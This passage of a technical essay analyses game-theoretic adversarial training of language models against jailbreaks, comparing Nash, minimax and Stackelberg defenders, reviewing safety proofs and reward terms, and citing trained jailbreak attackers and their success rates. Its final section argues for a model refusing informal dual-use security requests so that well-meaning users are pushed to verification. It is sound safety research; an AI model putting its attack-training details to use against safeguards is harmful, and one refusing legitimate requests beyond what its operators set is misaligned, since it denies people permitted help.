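A greater difficulty arises in an appendix, where they try to connect the theorem to the game they train on. They treat some of the extra training terms as restrictions on the players. The defender must not refuse harmless queries, and the attacker must still be able to produce harmless prompts. They say the theorem applies "verbatim" to this restricted game.

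The defender's half of the proof does not work here because the always-refusing policy refuses harmless queries and is no longer allowed. Showing that the defender would gain by switching to a forbidden policy does not contradict equilibrium. The attacker's half has a similar problem, since an attacker who always sends the same harmful prompt is not producing harmless ones.

The conclusion can fail as well as the proof. If the only possible replies to a harmless question are a refusal and an unsafe answer, every permitted defender must give the unsafe answer, including any defender at equilibrium.

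Two assumptions would repair the argument. First, every prompt has a safe reply that the rules permit, such as a refusal for a harmful prompt or a useful answer for a harmless one. Second, the defender can change its reply to one prompt without changing its replies to the others.

Suppose that training fixes the proportions of harmful and harmless requests, and that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt $x_0$. The attacker could keep its harmless prompts and replace every other harmful one with $x_0$. This would inflict the maximum loss of 1 on every harmful request, so the equilibrium attacker must already cause that much loss. The defender could then lose less by refusing the harmful prompts the attacker sends, which contradicts the equilibrium. The same argument applies if $x_0$ is harmless, with a safe answer in place of the refusal.

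The defender needs to be able to fix unsafe answers one at a time. Assuming only that some permitted policy is safe everywhere is not enough, because that policy might be less helpful on harmless prompts. If those prompts were common, switching to the policy could increase the defender's average loss.

Ambiguous prompts violate the assumption that a safe, permitted reply always exists. If the rules forbid refusing a harmless sender, the defender has to answer the painkiller question, and the poisoner gets the same answer. This conflict cannot arise under Liu and colleagues' scoring, because a classifier labels each prompt as harmful or harmless from its text. Identical prompts therefore get identical labels, though a label can still be wrong for the person asking.

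### Safe on average or safe every time

Wen and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. The proof treats the defender's reply to a prompt as a single response. If the defender draws its reply at random, the same reasoning limits only the average loss on that prompt, so helpful answers can offset harmful ones.

A game with two prompts shows that the objection is right. The best reply to prompt 1 is a refusal, which has a loss of 0. For prompt 2, a helpful answer has a loss of $-1$ and a harmful one has a loss of 1. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt 1, and the defender refuses it but would toss a fair coin between the two answers to prompt 2. The attacker cannot gain by switching, because prompt 2 also has an average loss of 0. The defender cannot gain either, because it already gives the best reply to prompt 1 and the attacker never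 sends prompt 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which half of the replies to prompt 2 would be harmful.

Half is also the largest share of unsafe replies that the theorem allows. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the replies to a prompt are unsafe, the average loss is at least $\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)$, which exceeds 0 once $\varepsilon$ is above one half. If helpfulness did not reduce the loss, so that every safe answer had a loss of exactly 0, a single possible unsafe reply would push the average above 0, and the guarantee would cover every reply.

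Wen and colleagues rule out such cases with subgame perfection, which requires the defender's reply to be optimal after every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They call a reply safe if its loss is at most 0, and they assume that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal. The lowest achievable loss $m(x)$ is then at most 0 for every $x$. A random reply has average loss $m(x)$ only if every answer it might produce has loss exactly $m(x)$, because a single worse answer would raise the average. Every reply the defender gives with positive probability is therefore safe.

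This is the separate-answers argument with a safe fallback added. The proof doesn't use the attacker's half of the definition or require a zero-sum game. Its conclusion is stronger than that of Liu and colleagues because it starts from a stronger premise, that the defender already answers optimally on every prompt, including those where no attacker would give it a reason to improve. The scoring that Wen and colleagues use satisfies the safe-fallback assumption, because refusing a harmless request earns 1 for avoiding harm and loses 0.5 for the needless refusal, so the total is still positive.

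The theorem also assumes that the defender's loss depends only on the prompt and the reply. In the training game, part of the score depends on the original request, which the attacker rewrites and the defender never sees. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same prompt, the defender cannot tell which request produced it. The prompt then does not begin a separate subgame, so subgame perfection places no condition on the reply to it.

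Requiring the defender to give the best reply for the likely mix of senders would not restore the guarantee. In the painkiller example, if a fraction $h$ of senders are harmful, the average loss is $h$ from answering and $0.5(1-h)$ from refusing. The defender should therefore answer whenever $h$ is below one third, and every harmful sender then gets what they wanted.

### An attacker who moves first on paper

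In deployment the defender moves first, but Wen and colleagues have the attacker move first, as do Liu and colleagues in their objective. When the model can choose every answer separately, this change in order doesn't matter in a zero-sum game, because the defender's strategy is still a rule that gives a reply to every possible prompt. The rule $\pi^\circ$ is optimal whichever prompt arrives, so the developer can publish it in advance without losing anything. Han and Zhu make the defender the leader and give it $-1$ for a jailbreak and 0 for a rejection, so a defender in their game can likewise secure 0 by always rejecting.

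When intent is hidden, both orders of play still have the same value if the players can randomise, but a best response to an attacker who has already committed may be a bad policy to publish. If the attacker in the painkiller example commits to a harmful sender a third of the time, answering and refusing both give an expected loss of $\tfrac13$, so always answering is a best response. A defender that published this policy would face a harmful sender every time and lose 1. It should instead publish its equilibrium strategy, which answers only a third of the time.

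### The argument for a unique equilibrium

In the game of Paulus and colleagues, each player pays a penalty for departing from a reference model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They observe that, for a tabular policy, the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The penalty makes each of these strictly convex, so that there is exactly one best distribution over answers. In losses, it is

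$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\ell(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem also splits into a separate problem for each original request, and it also has a single solution. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the two solutions form the unique Nash equilibrium.

The penalty also rules out the careless answers that Nash equilibrium allowed in the two-prompt game. The attacker's best strategy is likewise its reference distribution multiplied by positive factors, so it gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model could write and that preserves the meaning of the request. Any of these prompts might arrive, so the defender has to answer each of them optimally.

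But an optimal answer in this game is not always safe, because the formula never reduces the probability of an unsafe answer to zero if the reference model might give it. Paulus and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ in their experiments. At that value, if an answer scores 1 worse than a refusal, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the refusal by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Their argument is about uniqueness, and they give no counterpart to the two safety theorems.

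It also gives the defender information that the trained model lacks. The loss in their game depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, so the optimal policy they derive does too. They acknowledge in an appendix that the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest. Their table has a row for each combination of request and prompt, but the trained defender has only one row per prompt.

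For that defender, the $\ell(x,y)$ in the formula has to become an average over the requests that might lie behind $x$, weighted by how often each occurs and how often the attacker rewrites it as $x$. The best reply then depends on the attacker's strategy, but the uniqueness argument requires that it doesn't. The argument still works if the defender can identify the original request from each prompt. Otherwise there may still be only one equilibrium, but proving this would take a different argument.

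Because this game is general-sum, the defender's best policy to commit to may differ from its Nash equilibrium policy, even when the equilibrium is unique. A defender that moves first might gain by answering one prompt worse than it could, if this drew the attacker away from a more damaging prompt.

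## Which added costs keep the equality and which break it

A filter that stops attacks may also block ordinary users, which matters to the developer, and a working jailbreak may take the attacker days to find. If such a cost lowers one player's payoff without affecting the other's, the game is no longer zero-sum. Whether the Stackelberg and minimax defenders still coincide depends on which player's choice determines the cost.

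### Costs that depend only on the defender's choice

Suppose the defender's filters sometimes refuse harmless requests, and the attacker has no influence over what ordinary users ask. The cost of these refusals then depends only on the defender's strategy. Write it as $c(p)$, so that the defender's total loss is

$$D(p,x)=L(p,x)+c(p).$$

The attacker still cares only about success, so $U(p,x)=L(p,x)$.

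By the time the attacker chooses a prompt, $c(p)$ is fixed. Adding the same number to every prompt's score doesn't change which prompt scores highest, so

$$BR(p)=\arg\max_x L(p,x)=\arg\max_x D(p,x).$$

The attacker's best response is still the worst case for the defender, even though the attacker doesn't care about refusals. The Stackelberg and minimax defenders therefore both minimise $\max_x D(p,x)$.

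The Nash strategy is the same too. Adding $c(p)$ to the attacker's payoff does not change its behavior, because the attacker cannot affect $c(p)$, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. The attacker's payoff is then $D$, which makes the game zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies.

In the two-filter game, let running filter A cost 0.6 because it refuses so many harmless requests. The defender's total losses are then:

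| | Attack family 1 | Attack family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| **Filter B** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Filter B is now better against both families, so the Stackelberg, minimax and Nash defenders all run only filter B. The attacker uses family 1, and the loss is 0.5. The three agree only if they all count the refusal cost. A defender that minimised harm alone would still run filter A a third of the time and lose 0.567 in total, 0.367 to attacks and 0.2 to refusals.

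A smaller cost would not change the defender's mixture at all. If filter A costs $c$ and runs with probability $p$, the total losses are

$$\text{family 1: } 0.5-(0.4-c)p,\qquad \text{family 2: } 0.2+(0.5+c)p.$$

The cost adds $cp$ to the defender's loss against each attack family, so the two losses are still equal at $p=\tfrac13$. This remains the best mixture until $c$ reaches 0.4, after which the defender drops filter A. Below 0.4, the cost changes the attacker's equilibrium mixture instead. To keep the defender indifferent between the filters, the attacker must use family 1 with probability $(0.5+c)/0.9$, which rises from $\tfrac59$ with no cost to $\tfrac79$ at $c=0.2$.

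The derivation fails if the attacker can influence the refusals, as it can in the game of Liu and colleagues. The refusal part of their game stays zero-sum only because the attacker is rewarded for each needless refusal.

### Costs that depend only on the attacker's choice

Korzhyk and colleagues cite research on counter-terrorism which observes that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack even if the defender does not. Write $k(x)$ for the effort that prompt $x$ takes, so that

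$$U(p,x)=L(p,x)-k(x),$$

while the defender's loss is still $L$.

The minimax strategy stays the same, because it never depended on the attacker's motives. The Nash strategy may change. Imagine deducting $k(x)$ from the defender's loss as well. The defender cannot affect this deduction, so its best responses are the same as before, and the game becomes zero-sum with loss $L-k$. The Nash equilibria of the real game are therefore those of this modified zero-sum game. The defender's Nash strategy minimises

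$$\max_x\,[L(p,x)-k(x)],$$

which makes it the attacker-minimising strategy.

But the deduction was imaginary, and a Stackelberg defender has to count its full loss. If $x$ is a best response to $p$, then

$$L(p,x)=\max_{x'}U(p,x')+k(x).$$

The defender's loss equals the attacker's net gain plus the attacker's effort. The Stackelberg defender therefore wants to keep the attacker's net gain low and to steer the attacker towards attacks that take little effort, because an attacker only puts more effort into a prompt if it is more likely to work.

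Let family 2 cost the attacker 0.18 in the two-filter game, with no charge for running filter A. The attacker's net payoffs are:

| | Attack family 1 | Attack family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| **Filter B** | 0.5 | 0.02 |

When filter A runs with probability $p$, the attacker gains a net $0.5-0.4p$ from family 1 and $0.02+0.5p$ from family 2. These are equal at $p=\tfrac{8}{15}$, which is the defender's Nash strategy. The attacker still has to use family 1 with probability $\tfrac59$ to keep the defender indifferent, since the defender's losses have not changed. The defender's equilibrium loss is therefore still 0.367, despite the attacker's effort.

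The Stackelberg defender does benefit. If it runs filter A with probability $p < \tfrac{8}{15}$, the attacker uses family 1 and the loss is $0.5-0.4p$, which falls as $p$ rises. Above $\tfrac{8}{15}$, the attacker switches to family 2 and the loss jumps to more than 0.467. The best commitment is therefore $p = \tfrac{8}{15}$, where the attacker is indifferent and, by the usual convention, chooses family 1, so the loss is 0.287. Without the convention, the defender could run filter A 53 per cent of the time and lose 0.288.

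| Defender | Probability of filter A | Loss it expects | Loss if the attacker uses the worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax** | 1/3 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| **Nash** | 8/15 | 0.367 | 0.467 |
| **Stackelberg** | 8/15 | 0.287 | 0.467 |

The Nash and Stackelberg defenders use the same mixture but have different expected losses, because the Nash attacker mixes the two families while the Stackelberg attacker sees the mixture and chooses family 1.

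In both examples with a mixed equilibrium, a player's own cost changes the other player's probabilities. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) analyses a game in which the defender pays to secure facilities and the attacker pays to attack them. It shows that in equilibrium the attacker never targets a facility with a probability above the cost of defending it divided by the damage from losing it, because at any higher probability defending the facility would be worth the money.

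### When the defender misjudges the effort

The Stackelberg defender's advantage depends on a correct estimate of $k$. If family 2 is actually free, an attacker facing the $\tfrac{8}{15}$ mixture uses family 2, and the defender loses 0.467, which is 0.1 more than the minimax defender would lose.

A much smaller error does the same damage. The attacker is exactly indifferent at $\tfrac{8}{15}$, so it prefers family 2 if that family's true cost is 0.17 instead of 0.18. Such ties are typical of mixed commitments. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, an optimal mixed commitment leaves the attacker another best response that is worse for the defender.

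The defender can limit the damage by planning for a lower cost than it expects. If it plans for a cost of $\hat k$, up to 0.6, it runs filter A with probability $(0.3+\hat k)/0.9$. Its loss is then

$$\tfrac{11}{30}-\tfrac49\hat k\ \text{ if the true cost is at least } \hat k,\qquad \tfrac{11}{30}+\tfrac59\hat k\ \text{ if it is lower}.$$

Planning for 0.09, for example, gives a loss of 0.327 if family 2's true cost is 0.18 and 0.417 if it is zero. Underestimating the cost gives up some of the benefit, while overestimating it leaves the defender worse off than ignoring effort would. If the defender thinks the cost is either 0.18 or zero, comparing the two formulas shows that it should plan for 0.18 only if it gives that cost a probability above $\tfrac59$. Otherwise it does better with the minimax mixture.

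The effort an attack takes can also fall after the defender has committed. Paulus and colleagues trained an attacker model that writes jailbreaks without searching. With ten prompts per request, it got at least one harmful answer from the original Qwen2.5-7B model on about 56 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. PAIR and TAP, which refine prompts by querying the model repeatedly, succeeded on 45 and 49 per cent. Once someone has trained such an attacker, a commitment that relied on the effort of searching is out of date.

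### Strategically zero-sum games

Both derivations added to one player's payoff a term that only the other player controls. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) defines two games as strategically equivalent if they differ only by such terms. Such games have the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number also leaves its best responses unchanged. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that among transformations that alter each payoff separately, only these two operations preserve the equilibria of every game. Other changes may still preserve the equilibria of a particular game.

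A strategically zero-sum game is one that these operations can turn into a zero-sum game. The criterion that Korzhyk and colleagues give for such games, rewritten in losses, is that for some $\alpha>0$

$$U(\pi,x)=\alpha D(\pi,x)+a(\pi)+b(x).$$

The attacker's payoff must be a positive multiple of the defender's loss, plus a term $a$ that depends only on the policy and a term $b$ that depends only on the prompt. The refusal cost fits this form with $a=-c$ and $b=0$, and the effort cost fits it with $a=0$ and $b=-k$.

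*Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in the worst case for general two-player games, but that a linear program can solve a zero-sum game. A linear program can therefore also solve a strategically zero-sum game.

Only $b(x)$ can make the Stackelberg and minimax defenders differ. The factor $\alpha$ and the term $a(\pi)$ cannot change which prompt the attacker prefers, so without $b(x)$ the attacker still chooses the prompt that hurts the defender most. If $b(x)$ varies from prompt to prompt, the attacker may choose a less damaging one.

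Together, the two costs can also make the Stackelberg strategy differ from the Nash strategy, which neither cost did alone in the two-filter game. Suppose filter A again costs the defender 0.6, and family 1 costs the attacker 0.25 while family 2 is free. Filter B gives the defender a lower total loss against either family, so the minimax and Nash defenders run only filter B. The attacker then nets 0.25 from family 1 and 0.2 from family 2, so it uses family 1 and the defender loses 0.5. A Stackelberg defender runs filter A one time in eighteen, just enough to make the attacker switch to family 2, and the defender's total loss drops to about 0.261.

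The game is still strategically zero-sum, so the equivalence that preserves Nash equilibria does not preserve the best commitment. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives another example, two games with the same best responses and the same Nash equilibrium but different optimal commitments. Adding a term that only the attacker controls to the defender's loss does not change the defender's best responses, but it can change the best commitment, because different commitments can lead to different attacks and the term changes how the defender's losses compare across them.

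There is a simple test for whether a game is strategically zero-sum. Take any two policies and any two prompts, and compute

$$D(\pi_1,x_1)-D(\pi_1,x_2)-D(\pi_2,x_1)+D(\pi_2,x_2).$$

Applying the same calculation to $U$ cancels the terms $a$ and $b$, so the result for $U$ must be $\alpha$ times the result for $D$, with the same $\alpha$ every time. The three-target guarding game fails this test. For targets 1 and 2, the results are $-3$ for the defender's loss and $-2$ for the attacker's payoff. For targets 2 and 3, they are $-5$ and $-2$, so no single $\alpha$ fits both pairs.

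Yet Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies in such guarding games are still the ones that minimise the attacker's payoff. Guarding a target affects only attacks on that target, so we can rescale the stakes at each target separately and adjust the attack probabilities to compensate. In the three-target game, the attacker hits the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Guarding helps least at target 1, so the attacker hits it most often, which keeps the defender indifferent about which target to guard.

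Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, arrived at the class by asking when players can improve on a Nash equilibrium by coordinating, for example through a mediator who draws a pair of choices at random and privately recommends one to each player. They showed that strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which no such scheme can improve on an equilibrium where both players use all their options. The two-filter game with the 0.18 effort cost has such an equilibrium, so a mediator could not improve on it. Commitment still lowers the defender's loss from 0.367 to 0.287, and the attacker's net payoff stays at 0.287.

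### The reward terms of three training systems

The training systems of Liu, Wen and Paulus and their colleagues all add terms to the basic contest over harm and refusals.

| Term | Who receives it | What determines it | Can it separate the two defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Format** (Liu and colleagues) | Each player, for its own output | That player's output | No, if correct formatting is free |
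| **Faithfulness** (Liu and colleagues) | Attacker | The attacker's rewrite | Yes |
| **Format** (Wen and colleagues) | Attacker | The attacker's output | No, if correct formatting is free |
| **Swapped rewards** (Paulus and colleagues) | Attacker | The prompt and the reply | Yes |

The format terms reward a model for keeping its private reasoning separate from the text it shows the other player. The attacker's term has the form $b(x)$, but in theory it has no strategic effect. The attacker can format any prompt correctly, so a best-responding attacker always earns the same bonus, whichever prompt it sends.

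A defender that can choose every answer separately can also format its answers correctly without making them worse in other ways, but a real network may not be able to. Wen and colleagues apply the format term only to the attacker because applying it to the defender made the defender worse. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, a Qwen2.5-7B defender trained with the term answered 70 per cent of the prompts, compared with 94.5 per cent without it.

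The faithfulness term of Liu and colleagues rewards the attacker if a classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the original request. It depends only on what the attacker writes, but unlike formatting, it can conflict with doing damage. An attacker given a harmless request might do more damage by turning it into a harmful one, but would lose the bonus. A Stackelberg defender can account for this trade-off, while a minimax defender also prepares for unfaithful rewrites.

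If the bonus for faithfulness is large enough, the attacker always keeps its prompts faithful, so faithfulness is in effect a rule of the game. Paulus and colleagues impose this rule directly by never letting an unfaithful prompt win a comparison with a faithful one. For a loss that is otherwise zero-sum, the two defenders would then agree again, provided the minimax defender also excludes unfaithful prompts from its worst case.

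Liu and colleagues recast their extra terms as constraints because adding them to the payoffs would break the zero-sum structure, but that break is harmless for Nash equilibria. In the version they describe with penalties instead of constraints, each player is penalized only for its own violations, so the equilibria are those of a modified zero-sum game, however strong the penalties are. This does not establish that the defender in the modified game is safe.

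All three systems also penalise each model for drifting from a reference model. The attacker's penalty is a kind of effort cost, because it depends only on how the attacker writes prompts. The defender's penalty depends on both players, because training measures the defender's drift on the attacker's prompts. The attacker gets no reward for causing that drift, so even the two systems with a zero-sum core train on a game that isn't exactly strategically zero-sum. The departure is probably slight for Liu and colleagues, who give the penalty a weight of 0.01, a tenth of what Paulus and colleagues use.

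### Paying the attacker for gibberish

Paulus and colleagues gave up zero-sum rewards so that the attacker could not win by making the defender write gibberish. Their judge model compares replies on how fully they comply with the request and on how well they deflect it by offering something safe and related. The defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender does the opposite.

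With simple scores of 0 and 1 in place of comparisons, the replies to a harmful request work out as follows:

| Reply | Defender's loss | Payoff of a zero-sum attacker | Payoff with swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous answer** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Safe deflection** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gibberish** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gets the same reward for eliciting gibberish as for eliciting a dangerous answer, so it may learn to confuse the model without deceiving it. With swapped rewards, the attacker has to make the model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

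Under these scores the attacker's payoff is

$$U(\pi,x)=L(\pi,x)-G(\pi,x),$$

where $G$ is the probability that the model replies with gibberish. This depends on both the policy and the prompt, so in general it isn't a sum of a term for each player. It can separate the two defenders all the same. Suppose that in the original two-filter game, 0.3 of the 0.7 loss when family 2 meets filter A comes from gibberish. The attacker then nets $0.5-0.4p$ from family 1 and $0.2+0.2p$ from family 2, which are equal at $p=\tfrac12$. The Stackelberg defender runs filter A half the time and loses 0.3, while the minimax defender keeps to a third and loses 0.367.

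A defender that could choose every answer separately would never write gibberish, because a better reply is always available. $G$ would then be zero, and the swap would not change the attacker's payoff. The case for swapping therefore depends on how well training works. Paulus and colleagues argue for the swap because they expect training with a zero-sum attacker to end far from the equilibrium, with a defender that isn't robust.

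They attribute the zero-sum alternative to Liu and colleagues, but the objection applies less to that system than to a zero-sum version of their own game. Liu and colleagues use classifiers that check whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the classifiers label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, it counts as safe. With a weight of 1 on harm and 0.5 on refusals, gibberish in reply to a harmful request gives the attacker $-0.5$, compared with $1.5$ for a dangerous answer and $-1.5$ for a refusal. In reply to a harmless request, gibberish scores the same as a helpful answer, so the attacker gains nothing by causing it.

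The weakness of this scoring is that it gives the defender no reason to avoid answering harmless requests with gibberish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on the game alone can make ordinary conversation worse, so they optionally mix in examples of good answers.

The experiments of Paulus and colleagues don't settle whether the swap helps. The variant of their method closest to that of Liu and colleagues differs from it in at least two ways, swapping the rewards and training the attacker and defender as separate models. On Qwen2.5-7B, this variant lowered the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks from 16.8 to 14.9 per cent and of WildJailbreak's from 41.1 to 22.3 per cent, but raised that of HarmBench's plain harmful requests from 3.8 to 8.4 per cent.

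Their main method did much better, with rates of 4.7 per cent on the HarmBench jailbreaks and 8.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. These rose to 14.1 and 30.8 per cent when the judge scored replies one at a time, which means that much of the improvement came from having the judge compare replies in pairs. They also tested a fixed attacker and a different way of generating the training data, but they did not test their method with only the attacker changed to a zero-sum one.

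## What commitment gains when the attacker has other aims

In a zero-sum game, a defender that can randomise neither gains nor loses by committing first. If the attacker has other aims, committing first can help, because the defender can pick a policy that makes a less damaging attack more attractive. The 0.18 effort cost had this effect on a small scale, cutting the defender's loss from 0.367 to 0.287. The gain can be much larger if the attacker can choose not to attack, or can get help through a channel the defender prefers.

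### Why a leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Conitzer gives the idea behind the proof. Take any equilibrium $(p^*,q^*)$, write $D$ for the defender's total loss as before, and suppose the defender commits to $p^*$. Every prompt that $q^*$ uses is a best response to $p^*$, so the attacker is willing to send any of them. With favourable ties it sends the best response that hurts the defender least, and the smallest of several losses cannot exceed their average:

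$$\min_{x\in BR(p^*)}D(p^*,x)\ \le\ \sum_x q^*(x)\,D(p^*,x)=D(p^*,q^*).$$

The defender might have an even better commitment than $p^*$, but it can always fall back on this one.

A defender that commits to the minimax strategy $p^M$ loses at most its guarantee whatever the attacker does, so the best commitment cannot have a higher expected loss than that. The bound on the best commitment assumes that the defender has the attacker's payoff right.

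If the attacker doesn't break ties in the defender's favour, the defender's loss can fall anywhere in an interval. Conitzer reports that von Stengel and Zamir showed this interval is still more favourable to the defender than the corresponding interval for Nash equilibrium.

Conitzer illustrates the gain with a two-by-two game. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the leader's loss (3 minus the payoff Conitzer gives) and the second is the follower's payoff.

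| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The leader loses 1 less by playing Up than by playing Down, whatever the follower does, so if the players move at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader loses 2. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader loses only 1. Committing to play Down 51 per cent of the time is better still. The follower gets 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it still plays Right, and the leader loses 0.51. The lowest loss the leader can reach is 0.5, at an even split, if the follower breaks the tie by playing Right. In Conitzer's payoffs, the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 with a pure commitment and 2.5 with the best mixed commitment.

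The leader's commitment to Down has to be binding, because just announcing it would not work. Once the follower had chosen Right, the leader could improve its payoff by 1 by playing Up instead, and the follower would expect this.

### One linear program for each attack

The best commitment in that game leaves the follower indifferent, as mixed commitments typically do. A slight change in the mixture can therefore make the leader's loss jump, so a method that follows the slope of the loss may miss the best commitment.

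Conitzer describes a method that avoids this difficulty by fixing the attacker's response first. Number the policies $i$ and the attacks $j$. For each attack $k$, find the mixture with the smallest loss among those to which $k$ is a best response:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_iD_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\,(U_{ik}-U_{ij})\ge 0\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge 0.$$

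The first set of constraints makes attack $k$ at least as good for the attacker as any other. Each problem is a linear program, and some have no solution because no mixture makes that attack a best response. The defender solves the rest and uses the mixture with the smallest loss.

In Conitzer's game, let $d$ be the probability of Down. The program for Left requires $d\le\tfrac12$ and minimises $2+d$, so its best value is 2. The program for Right requires $d\ge\tfrac12$ and minimises $d$, which gives 0.5, so the leader picks the second. The constraint allows favourable tie-breaking by letting $k$ tie with other attacks.

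Computing the best commitment in a general two-player game takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, so it is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium.

Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk also combined these programs into one. Its constraints are those of a correlated equilibrium, in which both players willingly follow a mediator's advice, but without the conditions that make the leader willing to follow it. Removing constraints cannot lower the best value, so a committed leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

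### Screening that deters

Suppose a developer can run a slow and expensive screening model on a conversation. An attacker either attempts a jailbreak or stays away. Screening limits the damage from an attack and gets the attacker banned. In the made-up numbers below, the first entry is the defender's loss and the second is the attacker's payoff.

| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not screen** | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
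| **Screen** | 4, −5 | 1, 0 |

Let $s$ be the probability that the defender screens. An attack is worth $5-10s$ to the attacker, who is therefore indifferent between attacking and not attacking at $s=\tfrac12$. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker must also make the defender indifferent between screening and not screening. If the attacker attacks with probability $a$, the defender expects to lose $10a$ without screening and $1+3a$ with it. These are equal at $a=\tfrac17$, where the loss is $\tfrac{10}{7}$, or about 1.43.

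A Stackelberg defender solves one optimization problem for each attacker response and picks the solution with the smaller loss. To draw an attack, it must keep the screening probability $s$ at or below one half, so its loss of $10-6s$ is at least 7. To keep the attacker away, it must screen at least half the time, and its loss is $s$. It therefore screens half the time and loses 0.5, or slightly more if it wants the attacker to strictly prefer staying away.

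The minimax defender ignores the attacker's reasons not to attack. It loses $10-6s$ if attacked, which is always more than the $s$ it loses otherwise, so it screens every conversation to guarantee a loss of at most 4. The attacker doesn't attack a system that always screens, so this defender actually loses 1.

| Defender | Probability of screening | Attacker's response | Expected loss | Loss if the attacker attacks anyway |
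|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax** | 1 | Stays away | 1 | 4 |
| **Nash** | 1/2 | Attacks one time in seven | 1.43 | 7 |
| **Stackelberg** | 1/2 | Stays away | 0.5 | 7 |

The Nash and Stackelberg defenders screen equally often. The Stackelberg defender loses less because the attacker has seen the policy and does not attack. However, a defender that knew there would be no attack could reduce its loss by 0.5 by secretly turning the screening off.

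Some attackers don't mind a ban. If the defender thinks that a fraction $\theta$ of attackers will attack regardless of its policy, its expected loss is $1+3\theta$ under the minimax policy of always screening and $0.5+6.5\theta$ under the Stackelberg policy of screening half the time. The minimax policy is therefore better once $\theta$ exceeds $\tfrac17$.

Deterring attackers can also leave a defender worse off than letting them attack. If an unscreened attack did damage of only 0.4, a defender that never screened would lose 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would lose by keeping attackers away. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) separate what it takes to deter an attacker from how much a defender should spend. Their defender commits to one budget for finding weaknesses before attackers do and another for repairing those that attackers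 have already exploited. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to fund both activities, one of them or neither.

Both budgets lower the return on an attacker's search. If a jailbreak earns the attacker a fixed amount for each day it works, halving the repair time reduces expected earnings as much as halving the chance of finding one. In the simulations, faster repair could shorten how long a system stayed compromised without making a compromise less likely.

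A defender may be able to avoid the problem of deterrence by repairing every weakness. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this eventually works for a finite set of $N$ attacks if repairs are effective and permanent and each round of testing finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that any attack remains unrepaired after $t$ rounds is then at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so about $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ rounds reduce it to at most $\delta$.

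But $\varepsilon$ is tiny if $N$ is large. If testers report at most 1,000 attacks per round and a million attacks are unrepaired, they cannot have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each one. For 95 per cent confidence, the bound then requires about 16,800 rounds. Repairs that cover whole families of related attacks would shorten this, and Majumdar and Chavan extend their model to include them. They also show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when developers allow longer conversations, every individual attack may eventually be repaired while some attack always remains unrepaired. Deterrence is therefore still useful.

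### Refusing a request in order to redirect it

In a zero-sum game, a defender that can choose each answer separately does best by giving the best answer to every prompt, but in a general-sum game it may do better by committing to a worse answer.

Suppose someone wants help with a task in computer security that has both defensive and offensive uses. They can ask the model informally, or they can prove who they are and use a service for verified professionals. If they ask informally, the model can refuse or give a partial answer. The defender gains nothing from refusing, 1 from a partial answer and 5 from a verified user. Measured as losses from the best of these outcomes, the numbers are:

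| Request and reply | Defender's loss | Requester's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal request, refusal** | 5 | 0 |
| **Informal request, partial answer** | 4 | 3 |
| **Verified access** | 0 | 2 |

The requester plays the attacker's part in the game but may have good intentions. Once the requester has asked informally, the defender does better by giving a partial answer than by refusing. But a requester who expects a partial answer will ask informally, because a partial answer gives the requester a payoff of 3 and verification gives only 2. The defender then loses 4. If the defender commits to refusing informal requests, the requester goes through verification and the defender loses nothing.

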